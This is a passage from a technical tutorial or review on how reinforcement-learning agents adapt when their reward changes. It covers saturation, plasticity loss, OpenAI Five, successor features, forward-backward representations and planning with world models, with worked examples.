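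Suppose training has left one of two actions with a probability of 0.001, and a new reward makes that action worth 10 and the other 0. The policy's average value is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so the better action has an advantage of 9.99 and a gradient of 0.001 × 9.99, or about 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, its advantage is only 5, but its gradient is 2.5. The last column below gives the number of average updates needed to raise the better action's probability to at least 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1.

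| Probability of the better action | Advantage | Gradient on its logit | Updates to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.01 | about 510 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 56 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The most confident policy needs 510 updates, and about 450 of them raise the probability of the better action from 0.001 to 0.01. A fresh network starts near 0.5, so it doesn't need those 450. These counts assume average updates calculated with correct action values. A real agent estimates the gradient from the actions it tries, and it initially tries the better action about once in a thousand decisions, so most of its early updates contain almost no information about that action.

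Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, call this condition suboptimal saturation and name sudden changes in the environment after convergence as one of its causes. Their estimator uses errors in the critic and noise in the rewards to push the policy out of the saturated region. The problem can also occur without a change of reward. According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that softmax policy gradients can converge slowly and depend heavily on where they start. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that on some problems where only one action is rewarded, with a reward of 1, gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best value throughout an initial plateau.

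Designers usually counter saturation with an entropy bonus. Berner and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.01 worked best early in training, and they later lowered it to 0.001 to make the policy more deterministic. A policy from the end of such a run is therefore a particularly bad starting point for a reward that favours actions the policy now rarely takes.

When Berner and colleagues gave their agents control of a new action, the agents sometimes quickly learned never to take it, and so never found the few circumstances in which it helped. Early in training, the agents also learned to avoid Roshan, a creature they were too weak to fight, and they would have kept avoiding it once they were strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues therefore varied Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that even weak agents sometimes won.

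### Outdated values and oversized updates

In an actor-critic agent, a critic trained on the old reward can push the policy in the wrong direction. After the reward for the exit at L falls from 10 to 2, the critic still assigns turning left a value of 9, so at first the actor becomes even more likely to turn left. If every reward instead rises a hundredfold, the best policy stays the same, but the critic outputs 9 where it should output 900. Its errors, which were close to 0 at the end of training, suddenly become very large, and so do the gradients.

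The optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into changes of weight, may handle such a jump badly. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which normally makes the size of an update independent of the size of the gradient. With the usual settings, Adam multiplies a new gradient by 0.1 before adding it to the first average, but multiplies its square by only 0.001 before adding it to the second. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adam on Local Time* that when gradients become much larger after long training, the first update is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the intended size. According to their formula, updates grow to about 6.6 times the intended size by the twelfth, then slowly shrink.

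Ellis and colleagues kept the optimiser's averages when the objective changed and reset only the step count that Adam uses to correct them early in training. They tested this on ten Atari games with a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a network replaces the table. Resetting the count gave a score of 65.7 per cent of human performance, compared with 28.8 per cent for ordinary Adam and 23.5 per cent for a full reset, which also discarded the averages. In these tests, the objective changed suddenly because DQN periodically replaces the network that supplies its targets, while the game's reward stayed the same. The results show that sudden changes of objective hurt performance and that part of the loss is avoidable, but they don't measure the effect of a new reward.

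An old value function may be of little use even when the reward stays the same. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) continued training pretrained policies on six tasks, starting with either a Q-function pretrained on the same stored data or a random one. The pretrained Q-function gave little or no lasting benefit and slowed learning in several tasks. A Q-function's usefulness seems to depend on how it was learned. On a simulated running robot, *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found that Q-functions from three stages of ordinary interactive training all led to faster improvement and higher final scores than one learned from a fixed dataset. A designer may therefore do better to keep the policy and relearn the values, though neither paper tested this with a changed reward.

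### The primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Softmax saturation and outdated values affect a network's outputs, but training can also leave the network less able to learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the term "primacy bias" for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme demonstration, they let an agent collect 100 transitions on a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to run, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those transitions before resuming normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

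In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that made nine updates per step and performed poorly, and gave its entire replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from them.

Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network periodically while keeping the replay buffer. For soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method with an entropy bonus, resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps raised the average over the middle half of the results from 501 to 656. For SPR, an Atari agent with a five-layer Q-network, resetting only the final layer raised the same kind of average from 0.380 to 0.478. On a task where the original agent already did well, performance dipped after each reset and recovered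 within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

The reward never changed in any of these experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when it does. Still, the old experience was more useful than the old weights, which gives some support to training a fresh network on a buffer with recomputed rewards. However, resets do not always help. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), resetting the networks every 10,000 or 20,000 steps helped at first on a simulated reaching task, but then kept performance from rising further.

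Loss of plasticity is a broader term for a network's declining ability to learn new targets. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated it by turning the image datasets ImageNet and MNIST into long sequences of tasks. Networks of many designs became worse at learning new tasks as the sequence went on. Penalizing large weights helped substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Their method, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a small fraction of little-used units after each example, and appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

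One likely reason is that the weights have grown. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 per cent but a weight of 1 by only 1 per cent, so the same learning rate has less effect on a network with larger weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links this effect to loss of plasticity, and reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the learning seen early in training. It also distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new targets from those that fit them but generalise poorly to new inputs.

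Evidence from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. The agent's behaviour determines its data, so poor results may reflect either poor learning or uninformative experience, as the same group's 2024 paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* explains. In the group's best-known example, described in *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated ant trained with PPO had to keep adjusting its gait as the friction of the ground changed. It adapted well at first and less well as training went on. The friction changes altered the transitions but not the reward. *Plasticine* (2025), a set of benchmarks for the problem, argues that loss of plasticity becomes more severe as the environment changes more. If so, an agent whose reward changes only once should lose less plasticity than these experiments, with their long series of changes, suggest.

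### OpenAI Five and its rerun from scratch

The largest comparison of continued training with a fresh start comes from OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner and colleagues trained it for ten months while its game, inputs and network kept changing. About every two weeks, they converted the old network into one that fitted the new setting and played equally well, which they called surgery. To add an input, for example, they set the weights of its connections to 0, so that it had no effect until training changed those weights. When they changed the network's shape, they also set the learning rate to 0 for several hours so that the Adam optimizer's running averages could adjust.

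After the championship, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights in the final setting. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation by the time of the match (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand million million operations per second for a day). Rerun used about 150, roughly a fifth as much, and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The older network, carried over from earlier settings, had levelled off at a lower standard than Rerun reached.

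Starting over compares less well with continued training when the final setting is not yet known. Twenty fresh runs, one after each major change, would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days and, by Berner and colleagues' rough estimate, taken 40 months. Continuing also let them move to a new version of the game eight days before the match. Rerun benefited from what they had learned during the first run, including better training settings, so the first run's reuse of old weights may explain only part of Rerun's advantage.

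Reward weights were among the things that changed, but not the main ones. Berner and colleagues drew up the reward function once, at the start, and made minor adjustments when new versions of the game came out. Their list of major surgeries consists mostly of new inputs, actions, items and game versions, and leaves out small improvements to the reward weights. One part of the reward did change a great deal. A setting called team spirit, τ, controls how far the five players share their rewards:

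rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what player i earned and ρ̄ is the team average. If one of the five players earns 10 and the others earn nothing, the average is 2. At τ = 0.3 that player receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6, and at τ = 1 all five receive 2. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the original run, because giving more weight to each player's own reward provided clearer feedback early in training.

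Rerun's reward changed in the same way. After 13 days, its τ began to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two, while training continued from the existing weights. Its skill rating was 210 when the change began and 232 a week later, on a scale where a lead of about 8 points means winning 80 per cent of games. So even the run "from scratch" kept improving after a substantial change of reward about a quarter of the way through.

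The order of such changes can matter. Rerun got worse when it began to use an item called Divine Rapier, which other players can pick up when its owner dies. The original agents did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect this was because those agents encountered the item only after τ reached 1, when each agent's reward depended less on which teammate held it.

### Experiments that change the reward itself

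Freitag and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They used SAC and a similar method, TD3, to train simulated robots on the task reward alone until performance levelled off, then gradually added the auxiliary reward for smooth or efficient movement. They compared these robots with others trained on the full reward from the start. On four robot-arm tasks with an auxiliary weight of 0.25, the average success rate was 97.6 per cent for the robots whose reward had changed and 62.1 per cent for the others. For a mobile robot, the figures were 65.8 and 52.4 per cent.

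Old weights helped here because the full reward is hard to learn from scratch. Suppose an arm gets a penalty of 0.25 for each step it moves and a reward of 0.75 for each step it holds the cube. An untrained arm moving randomly rarely touches the cube, so it soon learns to keep still and get 0. An arm that can already hold the cube gets 0.5 per step while moving, so it keeps moving and can learn to do so more efficiently. On the arm tasks, the advantage disappeared when the auxiliary weight reached 0.75, and both groups almost always failed.

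Switching abruptly from one reward to the other worked nearly as well as changing gradually over 200,000 steps. The timing of the switch also made little difference, except that switching after only 250,000 steps gave worse results. Even then, the results were better than those from using the full reward throughout.

Freitag and colleagues also tested what the robots needed to keep at the switch, on two tasks with two runs each. Resetting the networks and keeping the buffer, with its rewards recomputed, briefly disrupted performance, but the robots ended up about as good. Keeping the networks and emptying the buffer made training less stable but led to a similar final result. On these tasks, either the old weights or the old experience was enough. This may be partly because the reward changed so slowly that even an emptied buffer soon filled with experience gathered under a reward close to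 the old one.

Other results are less favourable or less complete. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2025 study of self-driving trucks by Pathare and colleagues, which added reward terms in three stages and found the approach largely ineffective. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) alternated between two maze tasks, moving the reward, changing the layout or both. A DQN that continued training across tasks collected less total reward than an agent with successor features and transferred less to later tasks, but the main comparison did not include a new DQN for each task. In *DeepDiver* (2025), the score of a language model trained to search the web rose from 29.1 to 37.6 on a set of puzzles after a switch to a stricter reward, with almost no gain under the old one. This study also did not include a comparison with restarting.

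The old and new rewards in Freitag and colleagues' experiments also overlap, since a robot that has learned to pull a cube still has to pull it after the change. A reward for pushing the cube away would be a harder test. The old network could still help the robot find the cube and control its arm, but its policy would initially assign a high probability to the wrong action.

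## Agents trained in advance for many rewards

A designer who expects the reward to change can do much of the work beforehand by training the agent for many rewards and giving it a description of the new one as input. If the agent can then produce a policy without further training or planning, researchers call the approach zero-shot reinforcement learning.

### Networks that take the goal as an input

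The most direct method is a universal value function approximator, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015. An ordinary Q-network takes a state s and an action a. A universal one also takes a goal g, such as a location to reach, and outputs Q(s, a, g). The designer varies the goal during training so that the network learns how values depend on the goal.

In *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on goals it had not practised. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in eight directions. Their network combines several basic policies and several basic value functions, and the goal sets the weight of each. When given a direction between two it had trained on, the robot walked that way with only a limited loss of performance, although none of the network's parameters changed. This is a fairly mild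 test, because if the eight directions were evenly spaced, no new direction was more than 22.5 degrees from one the robot had trained on.

Generalizing to rewards outside the training range is harder. Suppose a designer trains a network on the three-state problem, gives it the reward x at exit b as an extra input and varies x between 0 and 4. The exit at L still gives 10 and exit a still gives 5. Turning right is then worth 0.9 × max(5, x) = 4.5 in every training example, so the network can fit its data perfectly while ignoring x. If x later rises to 20, turning right is worth 18, but a network that ignores x still outputs 4.5 and the agent turns left. If the designer had varied x between 0 and 30 during training, the network would have needed to use x to fit its data.

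The form of the description also limits what a designer can ask for. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that an agent trained to reach single targets cannot be told to go to the nearer of two targets, or to reach a target while avoiding forbidden places, because its input can specify only one target at a time.

Di Ventura and colleagues describe a more general scheme, functional reward encoding, which Frans and colleagues introduced in 2024. One network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short vector, which the policy and value networks take as input. The training rewards include rewards for reaching a target, linear functions of the state, and the outputs of random networks. Because the vector is short, different reward functions can produce the same vector, and the agent then behaves identically for all of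 them.

### Successor features

A universal value function has to learn from examples how values depend on the reward. Designers already know part of the answer, because values are linear in the reward as long as the policy stays fixed. The successor table made use of this, but it needed a column for every state or exit that might give a reward. Barreto and colleagues replaced the columns with a short list of features φ, chosen so that a weighted sum of them gives the reward for each step:

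r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight in w and adding the results. In one of their tasks, an agent moves through four rooms, picks up objects of three classes and heads for a goal. Four features are enough, one for each class of object and one for the goal. The weights set how much each is worth, so a new reward is a new list of four weights.

Substituting this into the definition of the action value for a fixed policy gives

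Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

= E[ φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w

= ψ(s, a) · w

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, ψ, is the list of successor features. Each one is the expected discounted amount of a feature that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. On the grid of 100 squares with 4 moves from each, four successor features take 1,600 numbers, while a successor table with a row for each move from each square takes 40,000.

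An agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, with features in place of rewards. When the reward changes, the agent needs only new weights. A designer can supply them, or the agent can estimate them by regression from steps with known rewards. If a weighted sum of four features gives the reward exactly, four steps with linearly independent feature vectors are enough to determine the weights.

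### Choosing among several stored policies

Successor features still describe one policy, so they inherit the successor table's failure after Change 2, when exit b rises to 20 and the old policy never takes it. Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing successor features for several policies, π₁ to πₙ. At each state, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

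π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

This is called generalised policy improvement. In the three-state problem, if the features record which exit the agent takes, the new weights are 10 for the exit at L, 5 for exit a and 20 for exit b. Suppose the agent has also stored a policy from an earlier task in which exit b gave a reward of 15.

| Stored policy | Score for turning left | Score for turning right |
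|---|---|---|
| Left at S, exit a at R | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Right at S, exit b at R | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |

The highest score is 18, so the agent turns right. At R it compares 20 with 5 and takes exit b. It has never trained on this reward. It would also choose correctly from S for any other combination of exit rewards, because the two policies together cover both exits at R.

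The agent can also do better than every policy it has stored. Suppose a corridor has a red object down one side passage and, further along, a blue object down another. One stored policy fetches only red objects and the other only blue ones. If both objects are now worth 1, the agent fetches the red object first because it is nearer. The red policy would then earn nothing more, but the blue policy would still earn a reward, so the agent fetches the blue object too.

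But each score is calculated as if the agent will keep to one stored policy after its next action. After Change 1, for example, an agent at the earlier state D still wrongly leaves for a reward of 3 instead of going on to S. The best plan is to turn right at S and take exit a, but neither stored policy does both, and the scores don't account for switching policies later.

Barreto and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. Suppose the stored policies were optimal for weights w₁ to wₙ, and every stored estimate of an action value under the new weights is within ε of the truth. Then the agent's loss compared with the best policy for w is at most

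2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here φ_max is the largest length of any feature vector, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. The agent should therefore do well if it has already solved a similar task. In the three-state problem with γ = 0.9, φ_max is 1 and the nearest stored weights are 10, 5 and 15, at a distance of 5. The bound is 2 × 5/0.1 = 100, while the actual loss is 0. If the agent has stored only the original policy, the bound is 400 and the actual loss is 9. These bounds are too loose to predict performance, but an agent can use the distance between weights to manage its memory, storing a new policy only when its weights are far from all the others.

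In the four-room task, Barreto and colleagues changed the reward weights every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. They compared their agent, which uses successor features, with Q-learning and with a method that reuses old policies by following them some of the time. The reuse method collected about twice as much reward as Q-learning, and the successor-feature agent collected more than twice as much as the reuse method. This was true even when the agent had to learn its own features during the first 20 tasks.

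Barreto and colleagues then trained a deep network to move a simulated two-jointed arm to 4 of 12 targets. While it practised one target, it also improved on the others, including the 8 on which it never trained. The features helped a good deal, because the researchers had supplied the arm's distance to each of the 12 targets, including those 8.

Storing separate successor features for each policy takes more memory as the number of policies grows. Borsa and colleagues' universal successor features, from 2019, instead use a single network ψ(s, a, w), which takes the reward weights w as an input and outputs successor features for the policy that is best for those weights. The agent no longer has to search through stored policies, but it again relies on a network to generalise correctly between the weights used in training.

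### Adding solutions together

An agent can reuse stored policies by choosing the best of them or by adding their solutions together. Addition does not work in general, because the best policy for a sum of rewards may differ from the best policy for each reward. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), Todorov identified a class of problems where a form of addition gives exactly the right answer.

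In these problems the agent moves at random if it does nothing, going from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s). It can change these probabilities to u(s′ | s), but pays a cost of Σ u log(u/p), which grows as its behaviour departs from the random movement. It collects a running reward r(s) along the way and a final reward R where the episode ends. If V(s) is the optimal value and h(s) = exp(V(s)), the Bellman equation becomes

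h(s) = exp(r(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) h(s′)

with h = exp(R) at the final states. The maximum has disappeared and the equation is linear in h. Take two tasks that share the same random movement, running reward and final states, and differ only in their final rewards R₁ and R₂. If a new task satisfies

exp(R) = c₁ exp(R₁) + c₂ exp(R₂)

at every final state, with positive c₁ and c₂, then h = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ at every state. The best policy for the new task is a mixture of the two old policies, each weighted at state s by its share of that sum. The solutions therefore add after exponentiation of the final rewards. They do not add in the rewards themselves.

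Suppose an agent at S drifts to L or R with equal probability, and the episode ends there. Task A gives a reward of 4 at L and 0 at R, and task B gives 0 at L and 2 at R. The table compares Todorov's mixture, with c₁ = c₂ = ½, with the correct solution for the average of the two rewards.

| Task | Final reward at L | Final reward at R | Best probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
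| B | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Solved by the mixture | 3.33 | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| Average of the rewards | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

The mixture solves a task whose reward at each exit is close to the larger of the two original rewards. It suits a designer who wants the agent to achieve either goal, but not one who wants a compromise between them. Todorov's theorem therefore does not support the Reward Bases model's method of adding up value functions for a weighted sum of rewards.

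The restriction to this class also matters because, according to Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, noise and controls must act in the same subspace. In the example, the agent can make a turn more likely only if that turn sometimes happens by chance. Within the class, the result is useful because it is exact. *Hierarchy Through Composition with Multitask LMDPs* uses it to build agents that carry out blends of several learned tasks at the same time, instead of one after another.

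In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues averaged the action values of policies trained with an entropy bonus and used the result as an approximate solution for the average of the rewards they were trained on. The approximation gets worse as the original policies disagree more. In the example above, averaging the action values at S gives the correct values, 2 and 1. But the stored values of S itself, 3.33 for task A and 1.43 for task B, average 2.38. The true value of S for the average reward is 1.62, so an agent deciding whether to go there would overrate it.

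### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the features or a separate procedure to learn them. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representation learns them together with the predictions. It consists of two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, which is a list of d numbers that selects a policy. The backward network B takes a later state and action. Each network outputs d numbers, and training adjusts them so that

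F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) ≈ m(s, a, s′, a′)

The quantity m is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ and a′ by an agent that starts with s and a and then follows policy z, divided by how common that pair is in the training data. The policy itself is

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. At each step, the algorithm draws a random task vector, samples some transitions and applies a temporal-difference update to the networks' predictions of future state visits. Each vector acts as a made-up reward, so the networks learn about many policies from the same data.

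When a reward r arrives, the agent computes its task vector as an average over the data:

z = E[ r(s, a) B(s, a) ]

As before, action values are linear in the reward, because any policy's action value is the sum of rewards weighted by its expected discounted visits. If F · B gives those visits exactly, the sum equals F(s, a, z) · E[rB], or F(s, a, z) · z. The policy π_z therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. That Q-function then satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so π_z is optimal for r.

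In the three-state problem, this repairs the failure after Change 2 because the predicted visits, unlike those in a successor table, change with the reward. Suppose B gives each exit its own coordinate, and the numbers are scaled so that z is the list of exit rewards. With z = (10, 5, 0), the best policy at R takes exit a, and F(S, right, z) is (0, 0.9, 0). With z = (10, 5, 20), the best policy takes exit b, and F(S, right, z) becomes (0, 0, 0.9), which gives a score of 18.

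A designer can compute the task vector z in several ways. If the reward is a known formula, the program evaluates the formula on stored experience. If the task is to reach one target, z is B for that target. Touati and Ollivier also added the vectors of two places to send an agent to the nearer one, and subtracted the vectors of forbidden places to make it go around them. These agents succeeded in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. If the agent has to discover the reward, it must explore again and average r · B over the places it visits.

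The average has to use the same distribution of states as the training data. Suppose exit b made up a third of the training data in the three-state problem but only one in thirty of the labelled samples. Unless the designer adjusted for this difference, b's reward of 20 would count as only 2, and the agent would wrongly turn left even though the labels were correct.

Touati and Ollivier compared their forward-backward agent with goal-conditioned versions of DQN. With enough dimensions, the agent matched them at reaching chosen targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the targets were 148 positions on the screen, DQN failed completely until the researchers added the relabelling of failed attempts described earlier. The forward-backward agent learned faster than this improved version.

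When d, the number of dimensions, is small, the networks seem to learn the broad layout first and blur nearby places together. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, while an agent with d = 75 represented the reward's location much more precisely. An exact representation exists if d is larger than the number of state-action pairs, which is 400 for the 100-square grid. Touati and Ollivier argue that four dimensions are enough for moving about on a two-dimensional grid, and about 100 worked for navigation from the raw pixels of Ms. Pac-Man.

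They also prove a guarantee for imperfect networks. If the average error in F · B is at most ε from every starting point, the resulting policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) in value for rewards no larger than 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 3, while the largest possible value is 100. But a designer cannot easily check that ε is this small in a large environment, because the true visits are unknown.

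Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors of three methods exactly in a four-room maze with 104 squares. Successor features with several stored policies had the smallest approximation errors, but when the number of policies was fixed, the loss from not having a suitable policy stored grew as features were added. Universal successor features removed that loss but approximated each policy less accurately. Forward-backward networks had no separate error from describing the reward, but lost more from compressing their predictions of future visits. The total errors were similar, so none of the three methods was clearly best.

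*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) presents a variant that is simpler to train, called one-step forward-backward learning. It predicts future visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once to get a policy for each task. Di Ventura and colleagues report that it performs well in experiments but point out that a single improvement does not guarantee an optimal policy. The random-policy table for the three-state problem had the same weakness.

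### Behaviour foundation models

Researchers call a large network of this kind a behaviour foundation model, by analogy with language models that one company trains and many people prompt for their own tasks. The prompt for a behaviour foundation model can be a reward function, a target position or a recording of a movement, and the program turns it into a task vector.

One example, Meta Motivo (Tirinzoni et al., 2025), controls a simulated human body with a 358-dimensional state and 69-dimensional actions. Its training combines forward-backward learning with a penalty for moving unlike the people in AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. Many strange movements might satisfy a reward for moving forward, but the penalty keeps most of the model's policies close to human movement. To make the body follow a recording, the program computes a new task vector at every step by averaging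 the outputs of B for the next few poses.

The formula for the task vector assumes that the networks are accurate, and with real networks it can produce a poor policy even when the model contains a much better one. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, attribute this finding to two studies from 2025, one by Sikchi and colleagues and one by Bobrin and colleagues. In the three-state problem, suppose that exit b was rare in training, and that the learned B for that exit was a fifth of its correct length. After the reward rises to 20, the formula gives z = (10, 5, 4) instead of (10, 5, 20). The agent then rates exit a above exit b and turns left. The model still contains the better policy, because the vector (10, 5, 20) would make the agent turn right and take exit b.

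Asadulaev and colleagues produced a similar failure in a ring-shaped world, where most of the training data came from near the inner edge. They defined rewards in the shape of a square, two circles and a cross. The standard formula gave task vectors that fitted the rewards where data were plentiful but blurred the shapes elsewhere. A search over task vectors recovered all three shapes from the same networks, which shows that the networks could represent them.

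Their search method, ZOL, starts from the standard vector and adjusts it by gradient ascent, leaving the networks unchanged. To score a candidate z without running its policy, it estimates how much more often that policy would visit each recorded step than the original data did:

c_z(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) E[ F(s₀, a₀, z) ] · B(s, a)

The expectation is over starting states and the policy's first actions. A ratio of 3 means the policy would spend three times as large a share of its discounted time on that step. To estimate the policy's return, ZOL subtracts the average reward from each recorded reward, multiplies the difference by this ratio, and averages the results. Penalties keep z near its starting point and stop a few very large ratios from dominating the average.

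Asadulaev and colleagues tested ZOL on ExORL, a benchmark that provides data from agents exploring without a task. They used 16 tasks with four simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged walker run or moving a point to a corner of a maze. Each task has a maximum score of 1,000. They compared ZOL with the standard forward-backward method and four others. HILP learns a map in which distance reflects the number of steps between states, and trains policies to move in any direction on it. TD-JEPA learns features and their future sums together. LoLA and ReLA, both from Sikchi and colleagues, also adjust the task vector, but they need new experience in the environment.

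| Method | Average score on 16 tasks | Collects new experience for each task |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 538.5 | No |
| TD-JEPA | 553.2 | No |
| ReLA | 585.8 | Yes |
| Forward-backward | 592.5 | No |
| LoLA | 616.9 | Yes |
| ZOL | 627.2 | No |

ZOL's average score is 5.9 per cent higher than the standard method's. Asadulaev and colleagues also report a 10 per cent gain, but this is the average of the percentage gains on each task, and a few low-scoring tasks account for much of it. For example, the score for making a simulated cheetah run rose by about half, from 125 to 190, still far below the maximum. ZOL had the highest score on only five tasks and tied for the highest on a sixth. On making a four-legged robot walk, it scored 411 and TD-JEPA scored 600.

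The gain was smaller on OGBench, a harder benchmark where the agent must reach distant goals or move objects. The average success rate over eight tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.47, with large variation between runs, and the standard method did better than ZOL on three of the tasks. Almost every method failed at arranging two cubes. Choosing a better task vector cannot help much if the model has no good policy for the task.

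ZOL did best when its search used few steps of gradient ascent and slightly worse with many, which Asadulaev and colleagues take as a sign of over-optimisation. The search can find vectors whose estimated return is high because the estimate is wrong, much as an iterative policy optimiser can exploit errors in Q.

It is debatable whether a method with such a search still counts as zero-shot. Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the strictest sense of the term for methods that produce a policy in a fixed amount of computation, no matter how many policies the model holds. They consider searches over stored policies a borderline case, because these take longer but create no new behaviour. ZOL is semi-amortised, because it still requires some optimisation for each new reward.

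### Rewards and places that training missed

Every method in this family can miss a reward that its features do not describe. Suppose an agent on an 11 by 11 grid has only three features, its row, its column and a constant, and later gets a reward for reaching the central square. If the data cover the grid evenly, the best-fitting weights for row and column are both 0, because the reward is equally far from opposite edges. The fitted reward is then the same everywhere, so nothing in it directs the agent to the centre. The agent would do better with a goal in a corner, because the fitted reward would increase towards that corner.

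Forward-backward networks learn their own features, but a finite list of them causes a similar loss. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0. If B gave the same output for exits a and b, and the two were equally common in the data, rewards of 5 at one and −5 at the other would cancel in the task vector. A designer can reduce the problem by increasing d or by deciding in advance what rewards may depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position. The agent could then pursue any reward based on position, but ignored everything else on the screen.

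As with retraining on old experience, the data must also cover the behaviour that the new reward favours, and Touati and Ollivier say that their method does not solve exploration. ZOL is designed not to rely on steps outside its data, which protects it from invented values but also keeps it from good behaviour missing from the data. Di Ventura and colleagues add that common benchmarks, including ExORL, may hide weaknesses in the representations.

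None of these methods can follow a change in the transitions, for the same reason that the successor table cannot. Relabelling the old data does not help, because the recorded next states are out of date.

Where the model comes close to a good policy, further training can close the gap. Touati and Ollivier suggest adding a small correction network to the predicted action values:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z + q(s, a)

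The correction q starts at 0 everywhere, so the agent first behaves exactly as the task vector specifies. Ordinary Q-learning on the new reward then adjusts q. The paper's experiments did not require this step, but it would let a designer recover details missing from the task vector without training a new agent from random weights.

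## Planning for a new reward with a learned world model

A planner works out new behaviour when it has to act, whereas an agent trained in advance for many rewards selects from behaviours that its networks already encode. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore exclude planning from zero-shot reinforcement learning. A planner needs a transition model, and when a problem is too large for a table, the designer trains a network, called a world model, to predict the result of each action. This network can learn without any reward. The designer can then give the agent a new reward and get new behaviour at the next decision, but each decision takes far more computation than a pass through a stored policy.

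### One decision, step by step

Model-predictive control often uses a search procedure called the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences at random.
2. Predict with the world model where each sequence leads.
3. Score each prediction with the current reward.
4. Keep the best few sequences and draw a new batch centred on them.
5. After several rounds, carry out the first action of the resulting plan, observe the new state and start again.

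Suppose a cart on a track has to stop at a chosen position. Its wheels slip, so it covers only 80 per cent of any move it attempts, and its world model has learned this. The cart is at 0, and the first batch contains six one-step plans.

| Attempted move | Predicted position | Distance from a goal at 3 | Distance from a goal at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3.2 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| −2 | −1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
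| −1 | −0.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

With the goal at 3, the best two moves are 3 and 5, so the next batch spreads around 4. Later rounds settle near 3.75, which takes the cart to 3. If the designer moves the goal to −3, the first two columns stay the same and only the scores change. The best moves are now −4 and −2, and the search settles near −3.75 without the cart needing to practice reaching the new goal.

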